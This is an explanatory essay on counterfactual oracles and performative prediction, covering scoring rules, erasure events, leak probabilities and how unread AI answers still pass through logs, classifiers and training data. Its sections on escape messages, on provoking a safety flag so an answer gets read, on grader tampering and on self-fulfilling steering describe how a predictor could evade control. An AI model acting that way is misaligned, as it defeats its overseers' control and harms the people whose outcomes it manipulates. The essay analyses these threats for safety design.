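# Why an AI answer that is generated but never read still affects the world

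## Why would anyone want an AI's answer to go unread?

An unread answer is one that an AI system has computed and that still exists somewhere, although no person has read it. Such answers matter to a family of proposals for safer AI that concern predictors (the older word is "oracles"). These are AI systems that answer questions with predictions or probabilities and cannot take other actions, such as sending emails or moving money. A predictor's influence on the outside world is supposed to come through the people who read its output, so several researchers have concluded that it should answer as if nobody will read it. They then treat an unread answer as if the system had done nothing.

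That last step is only approximately true. Generating the answer used computer time and electricity, and the unread answer is still stored in a file that other programs may process or someone may open next year.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Once people read a prediction or act on it, it can change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change economic activity and so make itself inaccurate. Their modern examples show that a prediction can make itself either less accurate or more accurate. A traffic service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Researchers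 now call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term to situations where predicting can change reality, especially the part being predicted.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They and Herbert Simon showed that a public prediction can still come true. If the outcome responds continuously to the published number, at least one number will match the outcome that results from publishing it.

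More than one forecast may be self-fulfilling. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers respond in their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published.

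Which of these a predictor would publish depends on how its developers score it. A scoring rule gives a forecast some number of points once the outcome is known. Let S(p, q) be the average score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no forecast scores higher on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores lower. Negative squared error is strictly proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a bolder forecast of 0.9 has 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, so the honest forecast scores better.

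Proper scoring rules give correct rain forecasts the best scores because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) cite a 1956 paper on scoring that states this assumption explicitly: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. They prove that without it, the classical proper scoring rules generally fail to give correct forecasts the best scores, even when a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist.

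If forecasting a probability p of a run on the bank makes the actual probability p, the forecast's average squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%, so the 90% forecast, which makes a run very likely, scores exactly as well as the 10% forecast, which keeps depositors calm.

The forecast with the best expected score may not even match the probability that results from publishing it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) assumes that publishing a forecast moves the true probability some fraction of the way toward it. For example, if that fraction is 0.2, the starting probability is 70%, and the audits Chan also models are left out, the best forecast under squared error is about 77%, but publishing it raises the true probability only to about 71%. A forecast of 70% would have been exactly right but scored slightly worse. Oesterheld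 and colleagues often found errors of more than 5–10% in their simulations.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two general ways to predict well. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means changing the world to make it easier to predict. Both improve accuracy scores.

Some people worry that very capable predictors will steer the world through their predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how to use predictive AI safely, warns that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a more ordinary example. A trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets a perfect score.

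These models and thought experiments do not establish that any particular AI system steers. Everitt and colleagues note that a system whose training labels arose independently of its answers keeps behaving as if its answers made no difference. The incentive to steer appears when the label is recorded after people have reacted to the answer, such as a share price after people have traded on the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves the question open for language models that learn from historical text. The model's own predictions never influenced that text, so training gives it no reason either to take them into account or to ignore them.

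### The counterfactual oracle

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design that removes the reward for steering but still lets people read answers. One round, or episode, runs as follows.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit at the end of the year.
2. The oracle computes an answer, y.
3. A random process decides whether an "erasure event" E occurs. If it does, no person sees y. If it does not, people read y and act on it as they please.
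4. Once F is known, an automatic system compares y with F and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule, but only if E occurred. In every other episode the reward is zero, however good or bad the answer was.

With squared error as the scoring rule, the reward is −(y − F)² when E occurs and 0 when it does not. Let μ stand for the expected value of F given E, and Var(F | E) for the variance of F given E. The expected reward is then

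−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (y − μ)²],

provided that the answer can affect neither whether E occurs nor what F turns out to be when it does. The answer y appears only in the last term, which is smallest when y = μ. So the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression and has no bearing on which answer is best. It could be one in two or one in a thousand, though a rare E leaves few scored episodes to learn from.

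The oracle fixes y before the random draw, so the number people read on an ordinary day is the same number that would have determined the reward if nobody had read it. Everitt and colleagues diagrammed the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by changing the actual world.

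Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the idea on a toy problem. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number i earns 26 − i if nobody reads the forecast. If the forecast goes out, the company earns

0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (forecast),

so a higher forecast partly brings about the higher profit. The network's error on unread episodes fell to zero. Its error on read episodes did not.

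The trained oracle's forecast for Company 20 is correct only if nobody reads it. The company's profit is then 6, as the oracle forecasts. If people read the forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. More training would not close the gap, because the oracle is rewarded only when its forecast goes unread, and it is already right in those cases.

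Suppose the same network were scored on published forecasts, which was not part of the experiment. The only forecast for company 20 that would come true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and squared error would push the network's answer there. The company would then earn 10.5, which is 75% more than it would have earned without the forecast. The error would be zero, so nobody could detect this effect from the accuracy record alone.

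The experiment confirms that a network can learn what the formula calls for. It doesn't show that unread forecasts have no effect outside the toy setting, because it builds in that safe condition by giving them no effect on profit. Higher profit is also a harmless outcome for a forecast to cause.

### What readers give up

A counterfactual oracle gives people a forecast for a world in which they did not see it, which is often what they want from a warning. Boeken and colleagues mention a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads officials to impose distancing, after which infections do not rise. The officials needed to know how many infections to expect without the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general: someone who asks which dangers lie ahead hopes that acting on the answers will keep them from coming true.

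The method suits other questions badly. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. A forecast made on the premise that nobody learns the answer does not apply once she reads it, because the premise is then false. Heitzig proposes letting the answer influence the outcome, but having the predictor report a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance, so that it cannot pick among self-fulfilling answers.

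The objection is right about the startup, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and O'Rorke's result, because they never claimed the oracle would be accurate when people read its answer. The missing 1.8 for company 20 is a drawback of using an oracle that gains nothing by influencing profits.

### Hiding, erasing and doing nothing

"Erasure" is a misleading word for what happens in the 2017 design, because Armstrong and O'Rorke use it to mean hiding the answer. In an erasure event, an automatic system keeps the answer, waits for F, compares the two and records a score. True erasure would mean destroying every copy of the answer so that nobody could recover its content, and the design cannot do that until the scoring is over because the system needs the answer to calculate the reward.

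Some later designs don't require actually hiding the answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasure events happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes asking a predictor about a world in which people never see its predictions. The paper describes this as significant progress but not a complete solution, because depending on how the imagined world is set up, the predictor can still have an incentive to manipulate the real one.

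The idea also appears in Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another computes the probability of an answer given a question. Training uses a fixed objective and no feedback from real-world results. But they concede that the system's answers reach people who act on them, and that several predictions might each be correct if the system made them.

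One of its safeguards is to ask the AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for example because the output is "immediately deleted". The deletion is hypothetical, so the user may still read the actual answer.

Bengio and colleagues warn that if the supposition flatly contradicts what the system learned in training, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number would count as correct. They therefore suggest having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the first copy's answer might do harm.

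The 2025 paper uses deletion as an example of having no influence. That is fair for many purposes, but it is a claim about the world, and it depends on what counts as doing nothing. Measuring the effects of giving an answer requires a baseline to compare against. If the baseline is meant to represent an idle system, it also needs a null action, the option that stands for "the system did nothing".

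Compared with an unread forecast, publishing the 6 for company 20 adds 1.8 to its profit. The figure could differ with another baseline. Heitzig's "no-information baseline" is the reaction to an oracle that refuses to answer, which people can see. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares the risk of releasing an answer with that of a visible "no prediction".

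An answer can go unread in three ways. That makes four cases to compare, including the ordinary one in which someone reads the answer.

| Case | Did a machine compute the answer? | Does a copy remain? | Has a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never computed | No | No | No |
| Computed and truly erased | Yes | No | No |
| Computed and unread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read | Yes | Usually | Yes |

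In the 26-company model, company 20 has a profit of 6 in each of the first three cases, because a forecast enters the formula only when people read it. In a real company, a forecast that was meant to go unread could still affect profit. Managers may know that it exists and wonder why nobody will show it to them, or an auditor may find the number in a log.

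## When does an unread answer count as having no effect?

A counterfactual oracle can work even if its unread answers have some effects. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, need only this step for their proof that honest answers earn the most reward:

E(F | E, y) = E(F | E) for every answer y.

If F is a company's profit, the equation means that in an erasure event E the expected profit is the same whichever number y the oracle gives. The reason given is that nobody reads the answer when E happens.

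When the equation fails, the oracle's target depends on its answer, and the oracle may gain by choosing an answer for its effects.

### What the equation has to mean

The equation is false for an outsider who learns the answer. If a well-informed oracle writes 10 rather than 3, that is evidence that the profit will be high, even if the number never leaves a safe. The proof instead needs the causal claim that replacing the 10 in the hidden file with a 3, and changing nothing else, would leave the profit the same. In a footnote about published answers, Heitzig similarly says that an oracle that models its own report as a product of its parameters should treat the report as an intervention, not as evidence.

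The equation also involves only the average of F, which is enough for some rewards but not others. One of the paper's scoring rules gives a reward of 2yF − y², which has no F² term, so only the average of F matters. Negative squared error, −(y − F)², is the same rule minus F², so the average of F² matters too. Armstrong and O'Rorke ignore this extra term because the oracle has no influence over it, but that lack of influence is a further assumption.

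Suppose a hint in a leaked answer makes managers more cautious, so that the expected profit stays at 10 but its variance falls from 4 to 1. The hint lowers the oracle's expected squared error by 3, so the oracle would accept being wrong by up to √3 (about 1.7) to include it. A safer condition is that the whole distribution of F given E, not just its average, is the same for every answer.

### Which routes break it

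The possible causes form a graph, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another:

- Someone asks a question. The oracle computes an answer, and people come to believe that an answer exists.
- The answer fixes what goes into the stored record. It also affects the running time, because some answers take longer to compute.
- The record may reach a later reader, who acts on it and changes the outcome.
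- The running time may change the outcome by delaying another program, or by giving a hint to someone who watches the clock.
- People's belief that an answer exists may change the outcome.
- A machine compares the outcome with the record and sets the reward.

The equation fails if a causal chain from the answer to the outcome still operates during an erasure event. The later reader and the running time both provide such a chain. People's belief that an answer exists does not, because it comes from the question and has the same effect whatever the oracle wrote. In Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the output likewise has to stay isolated until a machine scores it, but people are free to look at the question.

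The answer must not affect the random draw either. Under negative squared error, a scored episode earns a reward of zero or less, and an unscored one earns exactly zero. An oracle that could prevent erasure events would therefore guarantee itself the maximum reward by preventing all of them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves that, in graphs of this kind, a system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a chain of arrows still leads from that part to its reward once information links that are useless for the decision are removed. In a counterfactual oracle's scored episodes, there is no arrow from the answer to the outcome unless the answer leaks.

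The theorem shows only that an incentive is possible for some choice of probabilities. A leak that happens once in a billion episodes gives the same graph as one that happens every day, so the size of the incentive must be calculated separately.

A graph can also leave out an arrow that exists. The same paper mentions that certain sequences of moves in Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code, which nobody would have drawn in a diagram of the game. In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine and an oracle might tamper with it. The equation could then hold perfectly, with the answer having no effect on profit, and the oracle would still gain from a dishonest answer. The reply was that the risk seems much smaller if the answer sits in a memory buffer and the grader only computes a simple distance. That seems right, but it is a claim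 about engineering and can't be checked with the equation.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes an effect that swapping the number in the file would not reveal. A second AI system might predict the first one's answer, and people might read that prediction without anyone opening the first system's file. Changing the file afterwards would not affect the profit, but building a first system with different habits would. Training changes a predictor's habits, so the first system's unread answers could still be part of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The paper finds no clean way to make a model ignore all such situations, and concludes that people would probably have to ask it about worlds without any powerful AI systems.

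### Content effects and existence effects

A content effect depends on what the answer says, while an existence effect comes from producing any answer at all.

Suppose a company would earn 10 if nobody had asked for a forecast, but its suppliers hear that a secret forecast exists, become nervous and raise their prices. If the profit then falls to 9.5 whatever the forecast is, the existence effect is −0.5 and the content effect is zero. The equation holds, and the oracle's best answer is 9.5. If the profit is instead 9.5 after a forecast of 9 and 9.8 after a forecast of 11, the content effect is 0.3 and the equation fails.

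Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, similarly distinguish the impact of an AI's decisions from the impact of its mere existence. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is on. Any visible impact then comes from its decisions.

A predictor can't exploit content effects that nobody can foresee. Computing an answer produces waste heat, and two different answers produce slightly different patterns of it. Weather is chaotic, so that difference might eventually decide whether a storm hits the company's warehouse. The actual profit would then depend on the answer. But if nobody can work out beforehand which answer leads to the storm, the chance of a storm is the same for both, and so is the expected profit. The equation still holds because it is about expectations.

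For example, suppose an event happens if a future coin lands heads and the answer contains an even number, or if the coin lands tails and the answer contains an odd number. Changing the answer from even to odd always changes whether the event happens. But if the predictor cannot forecast the coin, the event has a probability of one half either way. If the predictor can forecast the coin a little and gives heads a probability of 51%, an even answer makes the event 51% likely and an odd answer makes it 49% likely, so the predictor can shift the probability by two percentage points. Whether an effect is exploitable therefore depends on how well the predictor forecasts, and an effect that is useless to today's systems might be useful to a better one.

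Bengio and colleagues base a formal definition on this idea in their 2026 paper. They consider reshufflings of the future that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails for some future coin flips. They prove that an event and its reshuffled counterpart always have the same honest probability, and they require the training process to have the same symmetry. Training that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads rather than an equally likely tails would violate this requirement. The symmetry does not constrain events that the past already determines, and a reader's reaction to a leaked forecast may be predictable enough to be almost determined.

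Armstrong and Levinstein would not count an effect as high impact unless someone could have predicted it, even when the result matters a great deal. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, and the breakfast tips a very close election. They argue that almost anything could have swung an election that close.

### Three reasons to ask

People have at least three purposes in asking whether an unread answer has any effect, and an effect that is harmless for one purpose can matter for another.

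| Effect of an unread answer | Does it give the predictor a reason to steer? | Does it change the forecast world? | Does it count as harm or benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A manager finds the stored forecast before the profit is known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers hear that a forecast exists, but not what it says | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waste heat changes the weather unpredictably | No | Not in expectation | Not in expectation |
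| A thief publishes the forecast two years after scoring | No, if only the current score matters to the predictor | No | Yes |

To remove the predictor's reason to steer events, the content of an unread answer must not affect the predictor's score in any way the predictor can foresee. Effects that come from generating any answer at all are harmless, because they occur whatever the answer says. Effects that occur after scoring are also harmless, provided that the predictor is indifferent to rewards in later episodes.

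A person who asks for the profit "without a forecast" wants to know about a world in which the forecasting made no difference. For the prediction to describe that world, the existence effects have to be small too. This can go wrong, for example, if someone asks a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer has to stay hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against.

The company in the experiment has an unread profit of 10. If people respond to every hidden answer by asking a second oracle, and almost always read its answer of 10, the profit will be about 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 13. The first oracle's best answer is then about 13, which is correct but describes a situation nobody was asking about. That answer has no influence on the profit, so the equation holds and the first oracle has no incentive to steer it.

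It also matters why nobody reads the answer. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so a model that has to assume they did may infer that something strange has happened. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that it might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and then predict what happens in that world. The paper suggests describing people who commit in advance to ignore the answer if a random number comes up a certain way. Chance then explains why they ignored it, so the model can infer little else about the world from that fact. This works only if the model believes the number was random.

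Counting the total harm from unread answers means including everything in the table, plus the electricity. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of impact comes closest to this. They describe the world by a very long list of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare how probable each combination of features is if the AI is turned on and if it never is, and take the largest difference. Because the comparison is with a world where the AI never ran, the measure includes existence effects. They leave out the AI's own electricity use, which would always reveal whether the AI was on, but they would keep the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to detect against normal variation.

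Bengio and colleagues compare releasing an answer with showing a visible "no prediction", so their comparison covers only the effects of release. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, but generating it has already used electricity, and the answer may already be in a log.

### What a small leak does to the best answer

Let L be the leak probability, the chance that someone reads an answer before a machine scores it, even though the answer was meant to stay unread. The values of L in the calculations below are illustrative, not measured.

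#### A company's profit

Take the same company, with an unread profit of b = 10. If a forecast y leaks, the profit is 0.7b + 0.6y. The average profit is then

(1 − L)b + L(0.7b + 0.6y) = b(1 − 0.3L) + 0.6Ly.

One kind of predictor doesn't foresee its own effect. Its developers keep refitting it to the average profit that followed its earlier forecasts. It settles where the forecast equals that average:

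y = b(1 − 0.3L)/(1 − 0.6L).

Another kind foresees its effect and minimises expected squared error, which is (1 − L)(y − b)² + L(0.7b − 0.4y)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

y = b(1 − 0.72L)/(1 − 0.84L).

| Leak probability L | Forecast after repeated refitting | Forecast that minimises squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 10.03 | 10.01 |
| 0.1 | 10.32 | 10.13 |
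| 0.5 | 12.14 | 11.03 |
| 1 | 17.50 | 17.50 |

The predictor with foresight moves its forecast less because a higher forecast widens the gap between the leaked and unleaked profits, which makes the profit harder to predict. It therefore keeps its forecast below the average profit. At L = 0.1, it forecasts 10.13, while the average profit is 10.31. This small amount of steering reduces the expected squared error only slightly, from 0.90 for an answer of 10 to about 0.88.

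A result from Oesterheld and colleagues suggests that smooth cases generally behave this way. They prove that the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most proportional to how steeply the outcome's probability responds to the forecast. They also note that a predictor can average over anything it is unsure of, which includes whether a leak happens. If people respond only when the answer leaks, the average response is L times as steep, so the limit on the error is also multiplied by L. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the limit is L × (steepness) × |p − ½|. With a steepness of 1 and a 1% chance of a leak, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half a percentage point.

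#### A bank run

The theorem holds only if people respond smoothly to forecasts, which they don't always do. For example, a bank run might have a probability of 0.4 but become certain if people read a forecast of 0.5 or more.

The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecast of 0.5 or more raises the probability of a run to q = 0.4 + 0.6L, because with probability L it leaks and causes the run. If q is at least 0.5, the best forecast in that range is q itself, with an expected squared error of q(1 − q). This is less than 0.24 only when q exceeds 0.6, which means L must exceed one third. (If q is below 0.5, the best the predictor can do in that range is to forecast exactly 0.5, for an error of 0.25.)

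A leak probability of up to one third does not change the best forecast. Just above one third, the best forecast jumps from 40% to more than 60%, and the probability of a run jumps with it. The logarithmic score has the same threshold because 40% and 60% are equally uncertain under that score too.

The one-third threshold depends heavily on the starting probability r. For r below one half, the threshold is (1 − 2r)/(1 − r), which is 89% for r = 0.1 but only about 4% for r = 0.49. If training adjusts a predictor only in small steps, the predictor might keep giving the honest forecast of 0.4 even past the threshold, because forecasts slightly above 0.4 score worse.

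#### An oracle that gains by escaping

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible message would get their oracle released if someone read it, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. The design is still safe under this assumption because nobody reads the message in a scored episode, but a leak could let someone read it.

Say that the escape message scores d points less than an honest answer if it stays unread. If it leaks, the oracle gets G points more than an honest answer would have earned. Trying to escape pays if LG > (1 − L)d, or

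L > d/(d + G).

If scores range from 0 to 1, an honest answer might average 0.9 and an unread escape message might score 0. Then d = 0.9 and G = 0.1, so trying to escape raises the expected score only if the leak probability is above 90%. But a long written answer could contain both a good forecast and an escape message. If the extra text lowers the score by only 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. A short numerical answer leaves less room to add an escape message.

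If the reward has no upper limit, no leak probability above zero is safe in every case. With a leak probability of one in a million and d = 0.9, the attempt raises expected reward whenever escape would add more than about 900,000 points. Armstrong and O'Rorke avoid this problem by assuming a "maximum possible reward".

All of this assumes that the oracle values only the reward for the current episode. An oracle that valued later rewards wouldn't need a leak to influence them, because people read its answers on ordinary days.

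### A limit based on information

The leak calculations require guessing who might read the answer and what they would do. A more general limit depends only on how much information about the answer can get out before scoring.

Let C be the combined capacity, in nats, of all channels from the answer to the rest of the world. This is the most information about the answer that the channels could carry on average. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.) The probability of any event up to scoring then differs by at most √(2C) between any two answers.

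The proof starts with a fair coin toss that chooses between the two answers. Let D be the largest difference the choice makes to the probability of anything the outside world receives.

1. What the world receives under either answer differs from the fifty-fifty mixture of the two by D/2.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the relative entropy between two distributions that differ by t at 2t² or more. With t = D/2, that is D²/2.
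3. The average of the two relative entropies is exactly the information that the channels carry about the coin toss, so it can't exceed C. Therefore D²/2 ≤ C, and D ≤ √(2C).
4. Later events can depend on the answer only through what the world received, so their probabilities can't differ by more than D either.

This standard is demanding because the limit grows with the square root of the capacity. Limiting the change in every probability to one percentage point requires a capacity of at most 0.00005 nats. At half a nat or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it allows any change.

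How close the formula's limit is to the true maximum depends on the channel. Suppose two answers have running times that differ by 1 millisecond, and random delays with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds hide most of the difference. The formula gives a limit of 5 percentage points for one observation, and the true maximum is about 4. The limit is much looser for a rare leak of the whole answer. If a file has a 1% chance of leaking, no probability can differ by more than one percentage point, but the formula gives a limit of about 12 even when only two answers are possible. It is better to use L directly for that kind of leak.

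The bound covers only the effects of an answer's content. If a company's suppliers panic because a forecast exists, and would panic just as much whatever its content, then C is zero but the damage could still be large. The bound also treats all events alike, so a shift of one percentage point could be in the chance of rain or the chance of a war. It applies to an average only if the quantity has a limited range. For example, if profit always lies between 0 and 26, the expected profit can differ by at most 26 × √(2C).

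It also doesn't justify the other design in Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people read but which can choose only from a short list. Even one noiseless bit is more than half a nat, and one of their examples allows five bits. That design depends on people making sure every answer on the list is safe. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that this can fail when two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit message, because the full message can be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Small leaks from many unread answers can add up in the same way, so C has to cover all the answers that might affect the event.

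## Which machines use an answer that no person reads?

"Unread" usually means unread by people. Machines process almost every answer a predictor produces, and the counterfactual oracle depends on this because a program has to compare the hidden answer with the outcome to compute a score. Some programs treat every answer alike, and a program can produce a content effect only if it behaves differently depending on the answer's content.

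### One answer inside an AI service

If a company's software requests a profit forecast from a commercial language model every night and saves the reply without showing it to anyone, several programs still handle that reply. OpenAI's developer documentation, as of November 2026, covers most of the steps in the table below for its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. The row on analytics comes from an OpenAI help page for customers who choose to share their data, and the rows on generation and backups describe how such systems generally work.

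| Step | What happens to the answer | Can its content alter what happens next? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | The model writes a piece at a time and takes in each piece before computing the next | Yes, the opening words shape the rest |
| Cache | The service may keep intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours, to reuse if a later request starts with the same text | Only the speed of a later reply |
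| Temporary storage | In background mode, the service keeps the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it | Not by itself |
| Safety check | A classifier labels the text as acceptable or as a possible violation | Yes, a flag can lead to a review |
| Usage log | The service records usage and billing data | Only through the answer's length, which affects the bill |
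| Backup | A program copies the file | Not unless someone restores the copy |
| Analytics | OpenAI looks for usage patterns and measures the model's quality | Yes, though one answer rarely matters much |

The customer's own software can matter more than anything inside the service. If a script orders extra stock whenever the forecast is above 10, the answer changes the profit without anyone reading it, whether or not the script is an AI system. The condition E(F | E, y) = E(F | E) then fails, just as it would if a manager had opened the file.

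Safety classifiers can determine which answers people see. Under one of its arrangements, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff review it. An answer's wording can therefore affect whether it stays in an unopened log or is read by a person.

The leak probability L then depends on the answer. The oracle described earlier loses 0.01 points by adding an escape message to a good forecast, but expects a net gain if L is above about 9%. Suppose that one answer in a thousand leaks on average, but reviewers open half of all flagged answers before scoring. An oracle that deliberately wrote something alarming enough to be flagged would face a leak probability of 50%, so the average of 0.1% would be the wrong number to use.

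Developers can also automate the review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for risks visible only across several interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic had instead begun keeping the data of business customers who used its most advanced models.

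Sharing only limited information about a text protects privacy, but the text's content can still have a large effect through a simple yes-or-no flag. If OpenAI suspended a customer's access because of a flag, the customer's business could suffer even though nobody had seen the text that triggered it.

### How a hidden score changes later answers

The grader in a counterfactual oracle has a more lasting effect than most of these programs because its score changes the oracle's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the oracle's answers. A hidden answer therefore influences later answers that people read. Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that "erasure" just means a random draw has selected the current question for training.

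With squared error, a standard training step changes each weight w by

−2η(y − F) × ∂y/∂w,

where η is a small step size and ∂y/∂w is how much the answer moves when the weight does. The hidden answer y appears in the formula, so a different y would leave different weights behind.

Suppose a simple oracle keeps one forecast per company and, after each erasure event, moves it a tenth of the way toward the measured profit. Company 20 earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast. If the unread forecast is 10, the next forecast is 9.6; if it is 2, the next is 2.4. When people read that next forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 9.6 = 9.96 in the first case and 4.2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 5.64 in the second. The later profit differs by 4.32 because of a forecast that nobody read.

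This effect is real, but it gives the oracle no reason to steer, because the grader computed the score from a profit of 6, which the hidden answer could not affect. The effect also fades. Each further erasure event removes a tenth of the remaining error, so less than 1% is left after 44 events. If one question in ten leads to erasure, that takes about 440 questions about company 20.

The channel also keeps the oracle up to date. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the usual procedure, in which developers collect and label data, train a system and then deploy it. The data become less relevant as the world changes, and the system may have learned patterns that hold only in the training set. Random erasure helps with both problems because any new question may be chosen for training after the oracle has answered it. An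 oracle that can't predict which questions will be chosen can't behave well only on those.

All this assumes that the training label, here the measured profit, is independent of the answer. Dai's post mentions a threat to the label that can arise without a leak. The oracle may predict that a hostile government or AI system will later take control of the labels, and then give answers that suit that party.

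The training method matters too. In the discussion under the post, the commenter Ofer describes a procedure that randomises all of a model's weights whenever it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. Only a model that keeps succeeding keeps its weights for long, so the procedure favours models whose current behaviour makes later episodes easier. When people read the answers, that behaviour could include steering the readers.

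Ofer withdrew the argument as it applied to gradient descent, the standard training method, but kept it for evolutionary methods. A gradient from one episode pushes the weights toward a lower error in that episode, even if this makes later episodes harder. Christiano added that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise reward within an episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, was less reassured because he thought ordinary training might still produce a system that optimises for later episodes, since such systems might be simpler or easier to find.

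Dai later doubted that a simple grader rules out tampering. Some systems might try to minimise the true distance between answer and label, while others might try to minimise the number that the grader records. Both kinds behave identically in every episode without tampering, so they can't be told apart by their scores. Christiano thought gradient descent would not select for tampering, though he accepted that a faked perfect score would stop the updates that might have corrected the behaviour.

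Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed dataset so that it doesn't update on live answers. They also rule out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release, since that would favour a version whose answers had made the world easier to predict. The predictor keeps no memory between questions.

If people later observe the consequences of the predictor's answers, they can add those observations to a larger dataset for a new training run. Until that run, the predictor can't adjust to changes in the world, whereas a counterfactual oracle learns continuously. Old answers can still shape the new model, but the current run doesn't reward the predictor for bringing this about.

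### When AI text becomes training data

An unread answer can also enter a later model's training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. A reply could become training data even if the user closed the window before it appeared. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and, by default, its business products and API, so the nightly forecast would normally not be used for training.

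Anthropic trains models on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that conversations flagged for safety review are a separate case, and that the company may use them to train models for its safeguards team. An answer that triggers a safety classifier could then help train the classifier that screens later answers. In a 2025 update to its consumer terms, Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training.

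A case from 2026 illustrates what can happen when a model's outputs return as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.

A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality caused ChatGPT to mention goblins more often. During training, a model produces practice answers and a reward signal scores them. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

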